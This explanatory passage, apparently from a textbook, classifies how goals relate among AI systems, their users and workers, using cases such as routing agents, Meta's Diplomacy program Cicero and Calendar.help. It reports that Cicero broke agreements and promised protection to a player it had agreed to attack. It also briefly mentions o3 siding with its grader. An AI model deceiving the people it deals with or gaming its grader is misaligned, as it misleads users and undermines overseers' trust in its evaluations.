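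Agents that think alike can cause a different problem. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the same routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. Any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction but did not all settle on one road. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, because people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided.

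### Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, players cooperate and compete at the same time. Seven players each control a European power in the period before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. They need allies to make progress, but promises are not binding, and an ally may eventually become an obstacle to winning.

Self-play is less suitable for Diplomacy than for chess or Go. Researchers at Meta used self-play alone to train a program on a version of Diplomacy without negotiation, and found its strategy incompatible with those of programs that had learned from human games. A player who expects conventions that the others don't follow will find it hard to form alliances.

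Meta's researchers therefore gave Cicero, introduced in 2022, several parts that a Go program does not need. They trained a language model on messages from about 40,000 human games. A planning program predicted every player's moves, partly from the conversations, and chose Cicero's. The language model then wrote messages based on Cicero's planned moves and the moves it was trying to get the recipient to make. Other programs filtered out messages that made no sense or would give away too much.

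The planner balanced what would benefit a player against what people usually do. It made the probability of a move proportional to

(probability that a person would play it) × e^(value/β).

This has the same form as the RLHF calculation, with human play in place of the original language model. Suppose people attack an ally 10 per cent of the time in some position, and attacking is worth 0.05 more than keeping the alliance. The planner gives the attack a probability of about 15 per cent if β = 0.1 and about 94 per cent if β = 0.01. The second figure would be a poor prediction of how people behave.

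Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more than one game. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran about two dozen more games and concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy, since it was still weak at persuasion and deception.

Meta described Cicero as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to. Its messages were supposed to reflect its plans at the time, but it could change those plans later. Park and colleagues have pointed to games in which it broke agreements, and to one in which it promised to protect a player after agreeing with another player to attack them. Basing messages on current plans makes lies less likely, but does not ensure that a program will keep its promises.

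### Calendar.help

Relations can also change as a system develops. Microsoft's Calendar.help arranged meetings for people who copied its virtual assistant into their emails. The assistant contacted the other person, agreed the details and sent an invitation. Prakash and Mathewson describe how its makers built it in stages. At first, expert human assistants did all the work. Crowd workers then took over some tasks, and software later automated a few of them. The makers expected to need less human help as they collected more data.

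Prakash and Mathewson use this history to illustrate changes in how closely human and machine intelligence are coupled, but the goals probably changed too. An expert who handles a whole request can see whether the meeting gets arranged, and may take pride in it or get credit for it. A crowd worker who only picks out a date from an email may never find out, and so has little stake in the result beyond the pay.

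Automation could then create a conflict. If workers' answers help train software that replaces them, they lose future work when it succeeds. Their goals are independent of the software's while they consider only the current task, but become partly adversarial once they consider next year's income. The user still wants only a meeting at a convenient time.

### A continuum or several relationships?

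One approach is to treat the three classes as the ends of a continuum, with most systems somewhere in between. This works fairly well for a single pair of parties. The laptop's buyer and seller have partly common and partly opposed interests, and so do two allies in Diplomacy. The tests on o3 also suggest that a model can side with its grader to varying degrees.

But a single position on a line from agreement to conflict cannot describe a whole chatbot. Its raters have no stake in its answers, its users want good advice, and training rewards the model for satisfying a grader. A designer could not use an average of these relations to decide whether to check the raters' work, ask users how they feel a month later, or change the grader. Independent goals also have no obvious place on the line, as the labeller's payoffs showed.

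The three labels therefore work better when applied to separate relationships within a system, allowing for mixed motives in each. This also makes changes easier to describe. For example, OpenAI's update gave more weight to users' immediate reactions without changing what a paid rater earned, and Calendar.help changed its workers' stake in the result but not what its users wanted.

Looking at one pair at a time has limits, however. Sixteen users with an agent each make 32 parties and 496 possible pairs, so a designer has to decide which pairs matter. Some problems also appear only in the group as a whole. Each agent on the crowded road had the goal of a short journey, and the goals of any two agents barely conflicted, but together the agents made nearly all of their journeys longer.
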